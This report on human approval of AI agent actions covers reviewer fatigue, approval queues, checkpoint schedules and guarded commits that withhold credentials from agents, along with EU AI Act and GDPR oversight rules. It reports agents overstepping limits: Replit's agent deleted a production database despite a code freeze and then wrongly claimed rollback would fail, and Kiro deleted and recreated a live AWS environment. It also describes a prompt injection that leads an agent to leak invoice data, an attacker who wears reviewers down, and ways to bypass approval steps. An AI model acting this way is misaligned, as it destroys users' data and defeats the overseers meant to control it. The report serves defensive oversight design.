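In this invented example, an agent takes 100 actions in a day. Ten of them each have a 5% chance of being wrong, and each mistake loses $10,000. The other ninety each have a 0.1% chance of being wrong, and each mistake loses $1,000. The reviewer catches 80% of mistakes when answering ten approval requests but only 10% when answering a hundred.

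| Policy | Detection rate | Prevented in the ten | Prevented in the ninety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about the ten | 80% | $4,000 | $0 | $4,000 |
| Ask about all, if the reviewer never tired | 80% | $4,000 | $72 | $4,072 |
| Ask about all, with a tired reviewer | 10% | $500 | $9 | $509 |

The drop in detection is steeper than the one among Anthropic's testers, but a smaller drop would support the same conclusion. The ninety extra requests can prevent at most $72 of loss, so asking about everything is worse once detection falls below 78.6%.

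A program that applies the rule to each action separately can ask too often. With d at 0.8, asking about any one of the ninety actions prevents an expected loss of 80 cents. If a request costs 50 cents, the program would ask about all ninety and exhaust the reviewer. The cost of each request therefore has to include the expected loss from the reviewer giving less attention to the others.

### A simulated reviewer with limited capacity

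Turan (2026) simulated this effect for coding agents in *Oversight Has a Capacity*. Turan labelled 125 actions, many deliberately hard to judge, as safe (42), needing approval (52) or to be blocked by the software (31). Simple rules and a language model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100, and every action at or above a chosen score went to a reviewer.

The reviewer was a formula:

```
r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))
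```

Here r is the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action, n is the number of requests so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 requests. Each further request lowers the chance by two percentage points, until it reaches 20% at the 65th.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to ask about | Dangerous actions that got through at that share | Dangerous actions that got through when asking about everything |
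|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Safety rises at first as the software asks a person to review a larger share of its actions, because fewer dangerous ones go ahead without review. If it asks too often, safety falls because the reviewer gets tired and approves dangerous actions.

The risk scores came from a real model, but no person reviewed the actions. Turan assumed the fatigue curve and acknowledges that the inverted U follows directly from it. The percentages don't carry over to real teams, partly because two-thirds of the actions in the set were dangerous. In ordinary work, where most actions are harmless, the safest share of actions to ask about would probably be much lower.

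The simulation also covers an attacker who hides one malicious action among many harmless ones to tire the reviewer. With a capacity of 25, software that asked the reviewer about 88% of harmless actions let the attack succeed 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. Software that asked about only 26% stopped every attack until there were about 100 harmless actions. This comparison assumes that the software that asks less often still sends the malicious action to the reviewer.

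*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer. When requests exceed it, the company should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

### Time spent waiting

Requests also delay one another. In the simplest queue model, a single reviewer answers requests in order, requests arrive at random, and review times vary. If the reviewer can handle μ requests an hour and λ arrive, the average time from request to answer is 1/(μ − λ) hours. A manager who can handle 20 requests an hour and receives 18 therefore answers each one an average of half an hour after it arrives, although the average review takes only three minutes. The half hour includes the review itself (MIT OpenCourseWare), so a request waits an average of 27 minutes before the manager opens it.

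| Requests per hour | Average time to an answer |
|---|---|
| 10 | 6 minutes |
| 15 | 12 minutes |
| 18 | 30 minutes |
| 19 | 1 hour |
| 20 or more | Grows without limit |

Waits are longer when review times vary. According to the general formula in Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, the 27-minute wait would fall to 13.5 minutes if every review took exactly three minutes. One disputed refund that takes an hour to investigate delays every request behind it.

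Bartolucci and Vivo also derive a rule for when a reviewer should check an AI's work. It has the same form as the expected-loss rule, but gives more weight to the reviewer's time as the queue fills. In one of their calculations, risky drafts become more common and the queue grows, so reviewers who had checked any draft with more than a 10.6% chance of error now check only those above 32.9%. They check less when there are more errors to find, even though the model doesn't include fatigue. The calculation uses assumed values, so it shows that this could happen even with sensible reviewers, but doesn't measure how often it does.

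A long wait can also defeat the purpose of asking. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a design for building legal obligations into agents, compares the expected wait with the time in which someone could still undo the action. If the wait is longer, the company needs more reviewers or has to block the action. In Besanson's example, purchase orders of €50,000 or more need approval, and the software refuses them if nobody answers within ten minutes. In the queue with 18 requests an hour, about 72% would still be unanswered by then, so the software would refuse many good purchases only because the reviewer was busy.

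### How often to check a long task

An early mistake by an agent can spoil every step that follows. If each of ten steps has a 90% chance of being right, the whole task succeeds only 35% of the time. Checking every step catches mistakes early but takes up the user's time, while checking only at the end may mean repeating most of the work.

In *When Should Users Check?*, a study for the 2026 CHI conference on human-computer interaction, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) looked for the schedule of checks that takes the least time. They first watched eight people use three commercial agents. When a result looked wrong, people usually went through the steps from the beginning to find the first error, told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid the rest.

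The model estimates the time for each of these activities and the chance that each step is correct. It then works backwards from the last step to find the checkpoints with the lowest expected total time. For a 16-step task, it places a checkpoint after nearly every step if the agent is right 70% of the time or less, but only one at the end if the agent is right 99% of the time.

The researchers tested the schedule on 48 people from a university community, using a simulated agent with planned errors. The tasks were filling a shopping cart, editing an image and playing a cooking game. Everyone did each task twice with different content, once with the model's checkpoints and once with a single check at the end.

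| | Check at the end | Model's checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 264.7 seconds | 228.9 seconds |
| Participants who preferred it | 7 | 39 |

The checkpoints reduced the time taken by 13.5% overall. They reduced it by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late. Every task in this comparison contained an error, whereas about a third would have none at the accuracy rates in the model. Checkpoints only add time to a task without errors, so the average saving in normal use would probably be smaller.

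The number of checkpoints seems to matter more than their exact placement. In simulations, the model's schedule was only slightly faster than the best schedule with randomly placed checkpoints.

This model accounts only for time, so it is unsuitable for the refund. Under it, an agent that is right 99% of the time could pay the $1,800 and ask the manager afterwards, when nobody can redo the step. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future systems could require a check before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems.

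A company can also limit the number of questions directly. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) capped eight models at one to three clarifying questions per customer-service task. It measured the burden on users by counting each question and adding a penalty if it was hard to read or unnecessary, such as asking for a price that the agent could look up. The limits reduced this burden by 36–73%, while the agents kept 86–94% of their task scores. The users were simulated, and the limits didn't apply to confirmations that company policy required, so the result doesn't show that a company can safely cap approval requests.

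### Judging what the steps add up to

Even a well-timed request doesn't help much if it leaves out the information that would reveal a problem. If the agent splits the $1,800 refund into four of $450, a manager who sees only the last one has little reason to refuse it.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example. A user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals of some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send it to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the tool, and the file name looks harmless.

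The consequence-oriented approval page shows the user's original restriction, the exact action and a statement of its combined effect: the attachment comes from raw invoice rows, and the agent will send it to the auditor. The reviewer can open the records behind that statement. Separate software keeps these records by tracking which files each new file came from, without relying on the agent's account.

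The researchers tested four versions of the page on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each version. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The original restriction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
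| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The evidence that organising it helped further is weak. After adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower when the information was organised, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. For violations that depended on several steps, people approved seven of 30 unsafe requests whether or not the information was organised.

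Better information also takes longer to read. The consequence page took twice as long as the short description, so a manager who could answer 20 requests an hour with short descriptions might answer only ten with consequence pages. If 18 requests arrived every hour, the queue would never clear.

The tracking software can also block actions without involving a person. It caught 107 of 120 violations in one test. In another, blocking the actions it flagged or couldn't assess reduced a small open model's unsafe actions from 52 to 6 in 120 attacks. Legitimate tasks completed fell from 104 to 100 out of 120. The software was much less effective when some of the agent's activity was missing from the records. Hossain and colleagues warn that people may become less attentive where violations are rarer than in their study.

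### Choosing when severe errors are rare

Companies can choose which actions to ask about in several ways:

| Method | How it works | In the refund |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Someone sets a limit or lists the actions | Ask about refunds above $500 |
| Risk score | Rules or a model rate each action | Ask if the score is 60 or more |
| The agent's own uncertainty | The agent estimates whether an answer would improve its decision | Ask if the photograph is unclear |
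| Learning to defer | A model trained on past cases predicts whether the agent or a person is more likely to be right | Send the case to a manager if managers judge such photographs better |

A serious objection to all these methods is that nobody knows p or L well for rare, severe errors. Suppose an agent has taken 1,000 actions of one kind without a mistake. The true error rate could be anywhere from zero to 0.3%, the upper limit at 95% confidence. If a mistake would cost $1 million, the expected loss per action is between $0 and $3,000. The expected-loss rule could therefore justify anything from no review to hours of a manager's time per action.

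Fixed rules work best under this uncertainty because they don't need an estimate of p for each action. A refund's amount is also a reasonable guide to L. But if the agent sends one customer's order history to another, there is no amount to indicate the danger, and a rule covers this only if someone anticipated it.

Risk scores cover more situations, but a score of 80 doesn't mean an 80% chance of harm unless someone has checked it against real outcomes. On Turan's difficult test set, the software caught every dangerous action only when it also asked about nearly every safe one. The labels were also open to dispute. A language model judged the actions in three roles, and called 87 of the 125 safe as a "pragmatic" reviewer but only 45 as a "cautious" one. Turan also had to choose L, and counted letting through an action that should be blocked as 50 times as bad as a false alarm. With a lower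 ratio, the software would have asked less often.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that scores can also produce mostly false alarms when errors are rare. If ten of 10,000 actions are dangerous and the software wrongly flags 1% of the rest, the reviewer gets about 100 false alarms and at most ten real ones.

An agent's own uncertainty is most useful for deciding when to ask for missing information. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) criticise fixed confidence thresholds because they need tuning for each task or ignore what is at stake. Their agent instead weighs the expected benefit of an answer against the user's effort. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in tests including medical diagnosis and flight booking. But when Zhang and colleagues adapted the method for their customer-service tests, the burden on users was slightly higher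 than with no limit on questions. An agent that is confidently wrong, or is following an attacker's instructions, also has no reason to ask, which is the larger weakness for severe errors.

Learning to defer uses past cases in which the correct answer is known. The model learns to minimise the total number of mistakes that the agent makes on the cases it keeps and the person makes on the cases it hands over. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) also takes into account how many cases the person has already handled, so the system can keep a difficult case when the person is tired. It was more accurate than earlier methods when the work was divided between system and person in the same proportions, but the tests used image classification and a simulated person.

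The basic version counts every mistake equally, so a wrong $20 refund matters as much as a wrong $10,000 one. A developer can give costly mistakes more weight, but that again requires an estimate of L. If the past cases include only two or three severe errors, the model also has almost no data for learning when such errors occur.

When errors could be severe, it is therefore safer to consider what the action could do before considering how likely it is to be wrong. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* reserves human review for actions that are irreversible, high-impact, unfamiliar or external, or where confidence is low. The shop can also reduce L directly, for instance by having the payment service refuse any refund larger than the original purchase. This limit protects the shop even if its estimate of p is wrong and the manager isn't paying attention.

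For common actions, the shop can improve its estimate of the error rate, p, by checking a random sample of those that didn't require approval. This takes a lot of work if errors are rare. At an error rate of 0.1%, the manager would have to check about 3,000 actions for a 95% chance that the sample included at least one error. At 20 an hour, that would take 150 hours, and the manager might still overlook the error.

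## Guarded commits and two production incidents: tying an approval to the action

Requiring approval for an action helps only if the agent can't take that action without it. In two incidents in 2025, agents had permissions broad enough to delete live systems. A company can prevent this by keeping passwords, access tokens and other credentials for dangerous actions away from the agent. In a design called guarded commits, a separate component holds these credentials and checks the approval before it acts.

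### Replit's agent and the deleted database

Replit is a platform where people build apps by describing them to an AI agent. In July 2025, the agent deleted the live production database of an app that Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, had been building for nine days. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

Replit used one database for both testing and live data at the time, and the agent had direct access to it. SaaStr admits it had never expected testing and live data to share a database.

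Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes the live system, and had told the agent not to proceed without human approval. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. But the freeze existed only as text in the conversation. Replit had no way to enforce it, and the database accepted the agent's commands with or without approval.

The agent later wrote that it had "panicked" when its queries returned nothing. This is weak evidence of the cause, because a model can write a plausible explanation that doesn't match what led to its earlier output. The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work, but he recovered the data.

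Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it "should never be possible". He promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation, according to NDTV. Replit also announced separate databases for development and production, better tools for restoring data, and a planning mode in which the agent can discuss changes but not make them. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that a planning mode would enforce a freeze.

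According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can't modify the production database and reads it through a read-only copy. When a user publishes a new version of an app, Replit flags database changes that could remove data and applies them only after the user approves. Users can still lose a column's data by mistake at this point if they rename the column but don't confirm the rename when asked.

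### Kiro and the AWS outage

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that engineers at AWS had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change a live system in mid-December, and that it had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". The newspaper cited four people familiar with the matter, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. The interruption lasted 13 hours and affected Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their AWS spending, in one of the company's two regions in mainland China.

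The Financial Times also reported that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers who ran them. The engineers didn't need a second person's approval for the changes, although AWS would normally require it.

Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the same problem could occur with any developer tool or manual work, and that no customers had contacted it about the interruption. Amazon also said the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", as quoted in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

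Amazon added that Kiro requests authorization by default before it takes any action. But Kiro's *Autopilot* documentation describes a default mode in which the agent changes files and runs commands without asking at each step. Commands that Kiro doesn't recognise still need approval, according to Kiro's *Privacy and security*. The engineers may have used an earlier version with different settings.

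It is unclear from the public accounts whether Kiro asked anyone before the deletion. If it did, it probably asked the engineer who was using it, not a second person.

After the outage, AWS required peer review for access to production systems and trained its staff. The Decoder thinks these measures fit poorly with the claim that the outage was simply a user's mistake. Amazon and the Financial Times disagree about whether to blame the AI, but both describe permissions that were too broad.

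### Who holds the credential

Before companies used agents, the person who approved an action often carried it out too. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of merging new code into a project on GitHub. The reviewer who approved the merge typically had the login that permitted it. Now an agent may hold that permission while the reviewer reads the code elsewhere, so the agent can merge it without waiting for the reviewer.

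The shop could have the same problem. Suppose its agent has a refund tool that pauses for a manager's approval. The pause works if that tool is the agent's only route to the payment service. But if the agent can also run shell commands and the payment key is on the same machine, it could send the $1,800 directly. It might do so if the refund tool failed and it looked for another way to finish the task.

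Bindschaedler and colleagues note that coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor restrict access to files and networks, but typically run commands with the user's credentials within reach. In *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, Nolan (2026) describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev let Claude Code make and carry out changes to a website. Because of a setup mistake on a new laptop, the automation deleted the live system, including years of course data, instead of duplicates. Grigorev restored the data with help from AWS. He wrote that letting the agent do everything had removed checks that should have prevented the deletion.

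The researchers suggest three ways to keep the credential away from the agent:

| Method | How it would work for the refund |
|---|---|
| Limited token | A separate component receives a short-lived token that is valid only for this payment |
| Network restriction | The agent's machine can't reach the payment service, and a proxy forwards a payment only after checking the approval |
| Sandbox | The operating system hides the payment key from the agent's tools and lets them only request a payment |

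Each method depends on correctly configured access controls, and Amazon blamed its outage on a misconfiguration. If the shop left a second payment key on the agent's machine, the agent could use it to bypass the approval check.

### How a guarded commit works

To "commit" here means to carry out an action that nobody can easily undo. For the $1,800 refund, the process would be:

1. A transaction manager, which is a program and not the shop's manager, opens a transaction for the refund. It fixes the version of the approval policy and notes which entries the ledger already contains.
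2. A validator checks the plan, a diagram of the steps the run may take. Every route to the payment must include the approval that the policy requires.
3. The software saves the evidence for the reviewer, such as the complaint, the order and the photograph, and records which version of the page displays it.
4. The manager approves, edits or rejects the refund. The software adds the decision to the ledger with the manager's identity, the time, the policy version, and hashes of the evidence and the payment instruction.
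5. The commit adapter, the only component that holds the payment credential, checks the ledger entry. It then pays the refund or blocks it.

A hash is a short code that software computes from a piece of data. If anyone changes the amount in the payment instruction, the instruction's hash changes too. The ledger is append-only, so the software can add entries but can't alter old ones.

An ordinary log might record that Alice approved a payment but not the amount. Temporal's event history can include the amount, but doesn't by itself preserve the page the manager saw. People also usually read logs after something has happened, whereas the adapter reads the ledger before it pays.

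Bindschaedler and colleagues compared their design with six kinds of existing system, including GitHub's merge rules, Claude Code's permission prompts and Temporal-style workflows. None provided all four of the design's checks without extra work, although developers could add some of them to a workflow engine.

An attacker who controlled the agent or the orchestrator could stop a payment but couldn't forge an approval. The design could still be defeated by an attacker who controlled the transaction manager, the validator, the ledger or the adapter.

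Each approval step takes its decision from a single person, earlier decision or automatic rule. If the shop wanted two managers to approve large refunds, it would have to extend the design. The researchers leave that extension for later work, partly because the software would need rules about conflicts of interest and whether the reviewers are independent.

### The four conditions and the refund

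The adapter pays only if all four conditions hold:

| Condition | What the adapter checks | What it would block |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The run passed through the approval that its route requires | The customer confirmed the refund, but no manager approved it |
| Policy and ledger | The decision used the policy version and ledger entries fixed at the start | The manager decided under an older policy |
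| Content | The payment instruction is identical to the approved one | The amount changed after the approval |
| Reuse or automation | Any earlier decision or automatic rule is valid for this case | The shop reused an approval from a manager who has since lost that authority |

To check the coverage condition, the adapter requires a record of the steps the run took. The workflow software supplies this record, never the language model, so model output stating that a manager was asked can't trigger a payment.

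The policy stays fixed for the whole transaction, so a pending refund keeps the old rules, like a pinned run in Temporal. To apply a new rule, the shop would have to start a new transaction.

Under the content condition, an approval doesn't cover a changed amount. Suppose the manager approves $1,800 and the agent then adds $300 for a broken grinder. The new instruction for $2,100 has a different hash, so the adapter blocks it and someone has to make a new decision.

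The manager can also change the amount. If the manager cuts the refund to $1,200, the software applies the edit before it writes the ledger entry. The entry contains hashes of the original instruction, the edit and the result. The adapter pays only the edited amount. A typing mistake in the edit would still count as approved.

The hash protects only what the instruction contains. If the shop's payment instruction included the order but not the amount, the hash would be the same for a refund of any size.

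The adapter can use each decision only once within a transaction. If the payment service doesn't reply, the adapter retries with an idempotency key based on the ledger entry. A second approval of the same refund would create a new entry and a new key, so the shop still needs its own record of paid requests.

### Reusing an earlier approval

Reviewers sometimes face the same decision repeatedly. A guarded commit can reuse an earlier answer if it passes three tests:

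- The approval policy hasn't changed.
- The circumstances match exactly, once the software has removed differences that don't matter, such as line endings in a file.
- The original reviewer's authority satisfies the current requirement, and the software has checked that it is still valid.

If any test fails, the request goes to a person. If all three pass, the software writes a new ledger entry for the current action and links it to the original decision. A reused approval can't serve as the source for another one.

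The developer has to choose what counts as the same circumstances. If the shop compares only the order number, the amount and the photograph, and the agent asks for the same $1,800 refund again a week later, all three match and the first approval releases a second payment. The comparison must also include what the shop has already refunded. Few refunds would then match, so reusing approvals would save the shop little work.

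An automatic rule can also replace the reviewer. The company has to state which cases the rule covers, what the software checks, which errors those checks can miss and how to reverse the result. The shop's rule lets refunds up to $500 go through without a manager, so the shop would have to add a check for several small refunds on one order that total more than $500, or list them as a known gap.

### Tests on recorded decisions

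Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the design on 271,035 records of past human decisions, not in a live workflow. The decisions were about code written by agents, machine translations for Wikipedia and suggestions from a writing assistant. For each record, the researchers calculated whether the system would have skipped the review and whether its decision would have matched the person's.

| | Code review | Translation | Writing suggestions |
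|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 33,056 | 236,532 | 1,447 |
| Reviews avoided by reusing decisions | 0.9% | 16.8% | 72.0% |
| Disagreement with people, as a share of all records | 0.04% | 5.3% | 27.6% |
| Reviews avoided with automatic rules added | 8.5% | 25.0% | 72.0% |
| Disagreement with rules added, as a share of all records | 0.1% | 10.6% | 27.6% |
| Disagreement with rules added, as a share of avoided reviews | About 1% | About 42% | About 38% |

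The rule for code let documentation-only changes skip review. It worked well by this measure, since the system disagreed with the recorded decision in only about 1% of the code reviews the rule avoided. The writing assistant had no automatic rule, so its figures didn't change.

Reuse alone did poorly in the other two cases. In translation, about 32% of the reused decisions differed from what the person had done. The system reused a decision if the source text, language pair and policy matched. It didn't compare the machine's draft or the rest of the article, either of which could change an editor's decision.

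A disagreement isn't necessarily the system's error, because the person may have been wrong. The measure also counts a harmless change of wording the same as a serious mistake.

None of the records showed whether the original reviewer had the authority to decide. The reuse figures therefore measure how often similar cases recurred, not how often a company could properly reuse an approval. The researchers tested the authority check only with invented credentials.

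They also tested the validator on 999 synthetic plans. Some were sound, and others had a missing approval step, the wrong kind of approval or a route that bypassed the approval. The validator classified all 999 correctly. The researchers generated the plans and faults themselves, so this tests the algorithm but not whether a real agent could get around the adapter.

In a third test, the software recomputed the hash of the reviewed item in all 252,386 records that included one, and every hash matched. This shows that the software can recover the same item later, but not that a reviewer would see the same page.

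### The translation rule that skipped too much

The automatic rule for translation skipped review of short passages from subjects the researchers had classed as low-risk. The software first checked that the translation used the right glossary terms and had a consistent structure.

Adding the rule raised the share of avoided reviews by 8.21 percentage points and the share of disagreements by 5.20 points. The rule skipped roughly 19,400 additional reviews, and in about 12,300 of them (about 63%) the editor had made a different decision.

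The rule's checks couldn't detect awkward language. A translation can use every glossary term correctly and still read badly. The researchers searched the 25,004 disagreements among all avoided reviews for certain patterns. They found 1,768 cases in which editors had smoothed the language, 1,531 in which they had moved phrases and 145 in which they had changed a specialised term. The other 86% matched none of the patterns, and nobody checked the search's labels by hand.

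The researchers could trace the extra disagreements to this rule because each ledger entry names the rule that replaced the reviewer. An ordinary log with the same field might have been enough, but they didn't compare it with the ledger.

They call the rule unsafe and don't recommend using it.

### When software ignores the answer

An approval step can also fail because the workflow never uses the answer. In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether rejected actions stop and approved ones happen. They ran public n8n workflows twice, once with an approval and once with a rejection, while blocking any real effects.

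Of the 59 workflows that could be compared, four carried out the action after a rejection. Three sent a customer a reply, queued a video for production or published a social media post without checking the reviewer's answer. The fourth followed its rejection path but recorded the status as "Approved". All four had an approval step before the action, so checking only the diagram would have missed the problem.

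The researchers chose workflows whose approval paths they could interpret, so the 6.8% failure rate doesn't apply to workflows in general. The sample was also small, so the 95% interval is wide, from 2.7% to 16.2%.

A guarded commit could repeat this mistake if a developer implemented its four conditions exactly as worded. They require a completed approval step and a matching payment instruction, without separately requiring the answer to be yes. Bindschaedler and colleagues clearly intend this, but the adapter's code has to check the answer.

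Deng and colleagues also found that some approved actions never ran. CrewAI, a library for building agents, recorded approvals after certain pauses in parallel work but didn't always schedule the approved step, so it skipped 336 of 672 approved actions. All 672 ran after the researchers repaired a copy of the library. Google's Agent Development Kit lost one of two approved cancellations when both approvals arrived in the same reply.

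The language models themselves made fewer mistakes. In 300 test cases involving an online shop, three models never carried out a rejected action, and they completed 293 of the approved ones. In some of the other seven, the model asked for confirmation again, once because it had found a price difference the customer might have wanted to know about.

A guarded commit doesn't guarantee that approved work is carried out. The adapter can prevent an unapproved refund, but if the workflow never calls it after the manager approves, the customer doesn't receive the refund. The shop could find such cases by regularly comparing approvals in the ledger with completed payments.

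In another experiment, a person approved a bank transfer on the condition that a certain reserve stayed in the account. A second payment reduced the balance while the transfer was waiting. The software made the transfer anyway in every test run where the person had approved it.

A matching hash wouldn't prevent this, because the transfer instruction hadn't changed. As with LangGraph and Temporal, the shop would have to add its own check of the refund history just before payment.

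### Valid approvals of bad decisions

Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that the four conditions can't show whether the reviewer or rule made the right decision. If Anthropic's testers had used a guarded commit, the ledger would have recorded their 910 approvals of dangerous commands as valid.

Keeping the credential from the agent also doesn't help when a person acts on its bad advice. Amazon's shopping website had several outages in March 2026, unrelated to the AWS incident. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports Amazon's explanation that only one involved AI tools. An engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Because the engineer took the action, a check on the agent's own actions wouldn't have prevented the mistake.

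A ledger could help the company investigate afterwards. If the saved evidence included the outdated page, an investigator could see that the reviewer had relied on it. The ledger would not include information from elsewhere. For example, if the shop's manager approved the refund because of a telephone call with the customer, the ledger would contain the photograph and the order but no record of the call.

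## The EU AI Act and who answers for an approved action

An approval record can name the manager who approved a payment without showing whether the manager reviewed it properly, or who owes the customer money if it was wrong. Two European Union laws are relevant to these questions. The AI Act sets rules for human oversight of some AI systems, but they don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts important decisions that software makes alone, and this restriction can still apply when a person clicks to approve the decision at the end.

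### What Article 14 requires

The AI Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it in its own work. Article 14 applies to high-risk systems, a legal category that includes software for scoring loan applicants. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They must build in oversight measures or specify measures for the deployer to carry out, and these must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text.

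| What the overseer must be able to do | In a loan workflow | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it | The reviewer knows that the agent often misreads self-employed income | The page doesn't show who is self-employed |
| Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output | Training covers the problem | The reviewer knows about the bias and still clicks "accept" |
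| Interpret the output correctly | The reviewer knows whether a score of 82 is good or bad | The score hides a missing document |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | The reviewer can lend to someone the agent would refuse | The bank marks down staff who override often |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | The reviewer can halt the run | The agent has already sent the refusal |

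Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. That rule has exceptions for policing and border control. For other systems, the article sets no minimum number of errors that an overseer must catch.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties as they stood before this year's amendments. Under that version, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, stop using it if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk, and tell people when it helps to make decisions about them.

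Deployers must also keep the automatic system logs they control for at least six months. A borrower might complain after a year, and a company that kept logs only for the minimum period could have none left to check. Banks must keep the logs with the records that financial law requires.

### Which workflows the Act covers, and from when

The Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. That law took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament Research timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

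The delay was partly because Europe's standards bodies had missed their deadlines. The Act presumes that a company complies if it follows an official standard, but by October 2026 only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, was available.

The European Commission's *AI Act* classifies a workflow as high-risk by its use, so a simple scoring program can be high-risk when an agent that acts alone for days is not. The listed uses include sorting job applications, scoring exams and assessing borrowers. Customer refunds aren't listed, so the shop's $1,800 payment would probably never come under Article 14. A coding agent usually wouldn't either, unless it served, for example, as a safety component of a transport network.

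A company can't avoid the rules by dividing the work among several agents. Suppose one agent reads payslips, another checks addresses and a third program scores the applicant. Under draft guidelines the Commission published in May 2026, the three would count as a single system if each output influences the decision, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High Risk* (2026). The law firm also warns suppliers that promoting a general-purpose product for a high-risk use can cause it to be classified as high-risk.

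### When a person's decision still counts as automated

Article 22 of the GDPR protects people from decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the result. A policy like τ-bench's, which allows a transfer to a human only when the agent can't handle the request, could therefore be unlawful for an agent that makes such decisions.

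If any human involvement were enough to avoid Article 22, a company could avoid it by having someone click to approve each decision. The EU's highest court, the CJEU, considered a related problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment after the German credit agency involved. A lender had turned down a woman, referred to as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

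The CJEU disagreed. According to the German court that had referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. The CJEU held that producing a score that plays such a "determining role" is itself an automated decision. Otherwise applicants might get no explanation of the score, because the bank that makes the decision usually can't explain it and the agency that can would have no duty to. The CJEU also read Article 22 as a prohibition, so a company can breach it even if nobody complains.

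The result depended on a factual finding about how strongly lenders relied on the score (Verfassungsblog, a legal blog, 2023), so the judgment doesn't turn every recommendation into a decision. The case also involved two separate companies, whereas a bank that runs its own agent could argue that no gap exists, because it makes the decision and has the explanation.

That argument wouldn't help much if the bank's own review were just a formality. The EU's data protection authorities wrote in their 2018 *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* that a company can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

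### A loan reviewer who takes six seconds

In an invented example, a bank's agent assesses 300 loan applications a day and recommends approving 240 and refusing 60. An employee spends about six seconds reviewing each recommendation, or about half an hour a day in total, and accepts 294 (98%).

The acceptance rate proves little because the agent may simply be right, as with Claude Code's approval rate. Separating recommendations to approve from recommendations to refuse is more revealing. If all six changes turned an approval into a refusal, every applicant the agent recommended refusing was refused, and the human step made no difference to them. That is close to the pattern in the SCHUFA case.

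The six seconds are stronger evidence. Nobody can read payslips, bank statements and a credit history in that time, although a reviewer could confirm that an applicant is under 18. Given both figures, the bank would probably have difficulty showing that a person made these decisions.

An organisation chart wouldn't help. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from an association of privacy professionals, lists better evidence for the AI Act's oversight duty: a named reviewer, the authority to decide, a trigger for stepping in, an escalation route and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. These items show that a procedure exists. To show that the employee used it, the bank would need further records:

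| Record | What would suggest real review | Why it isn't conclusive |
|---|---|---|
| Documents opened for each case | The reviewer opened the payslips before refusing | Opening a file isn't reading it |
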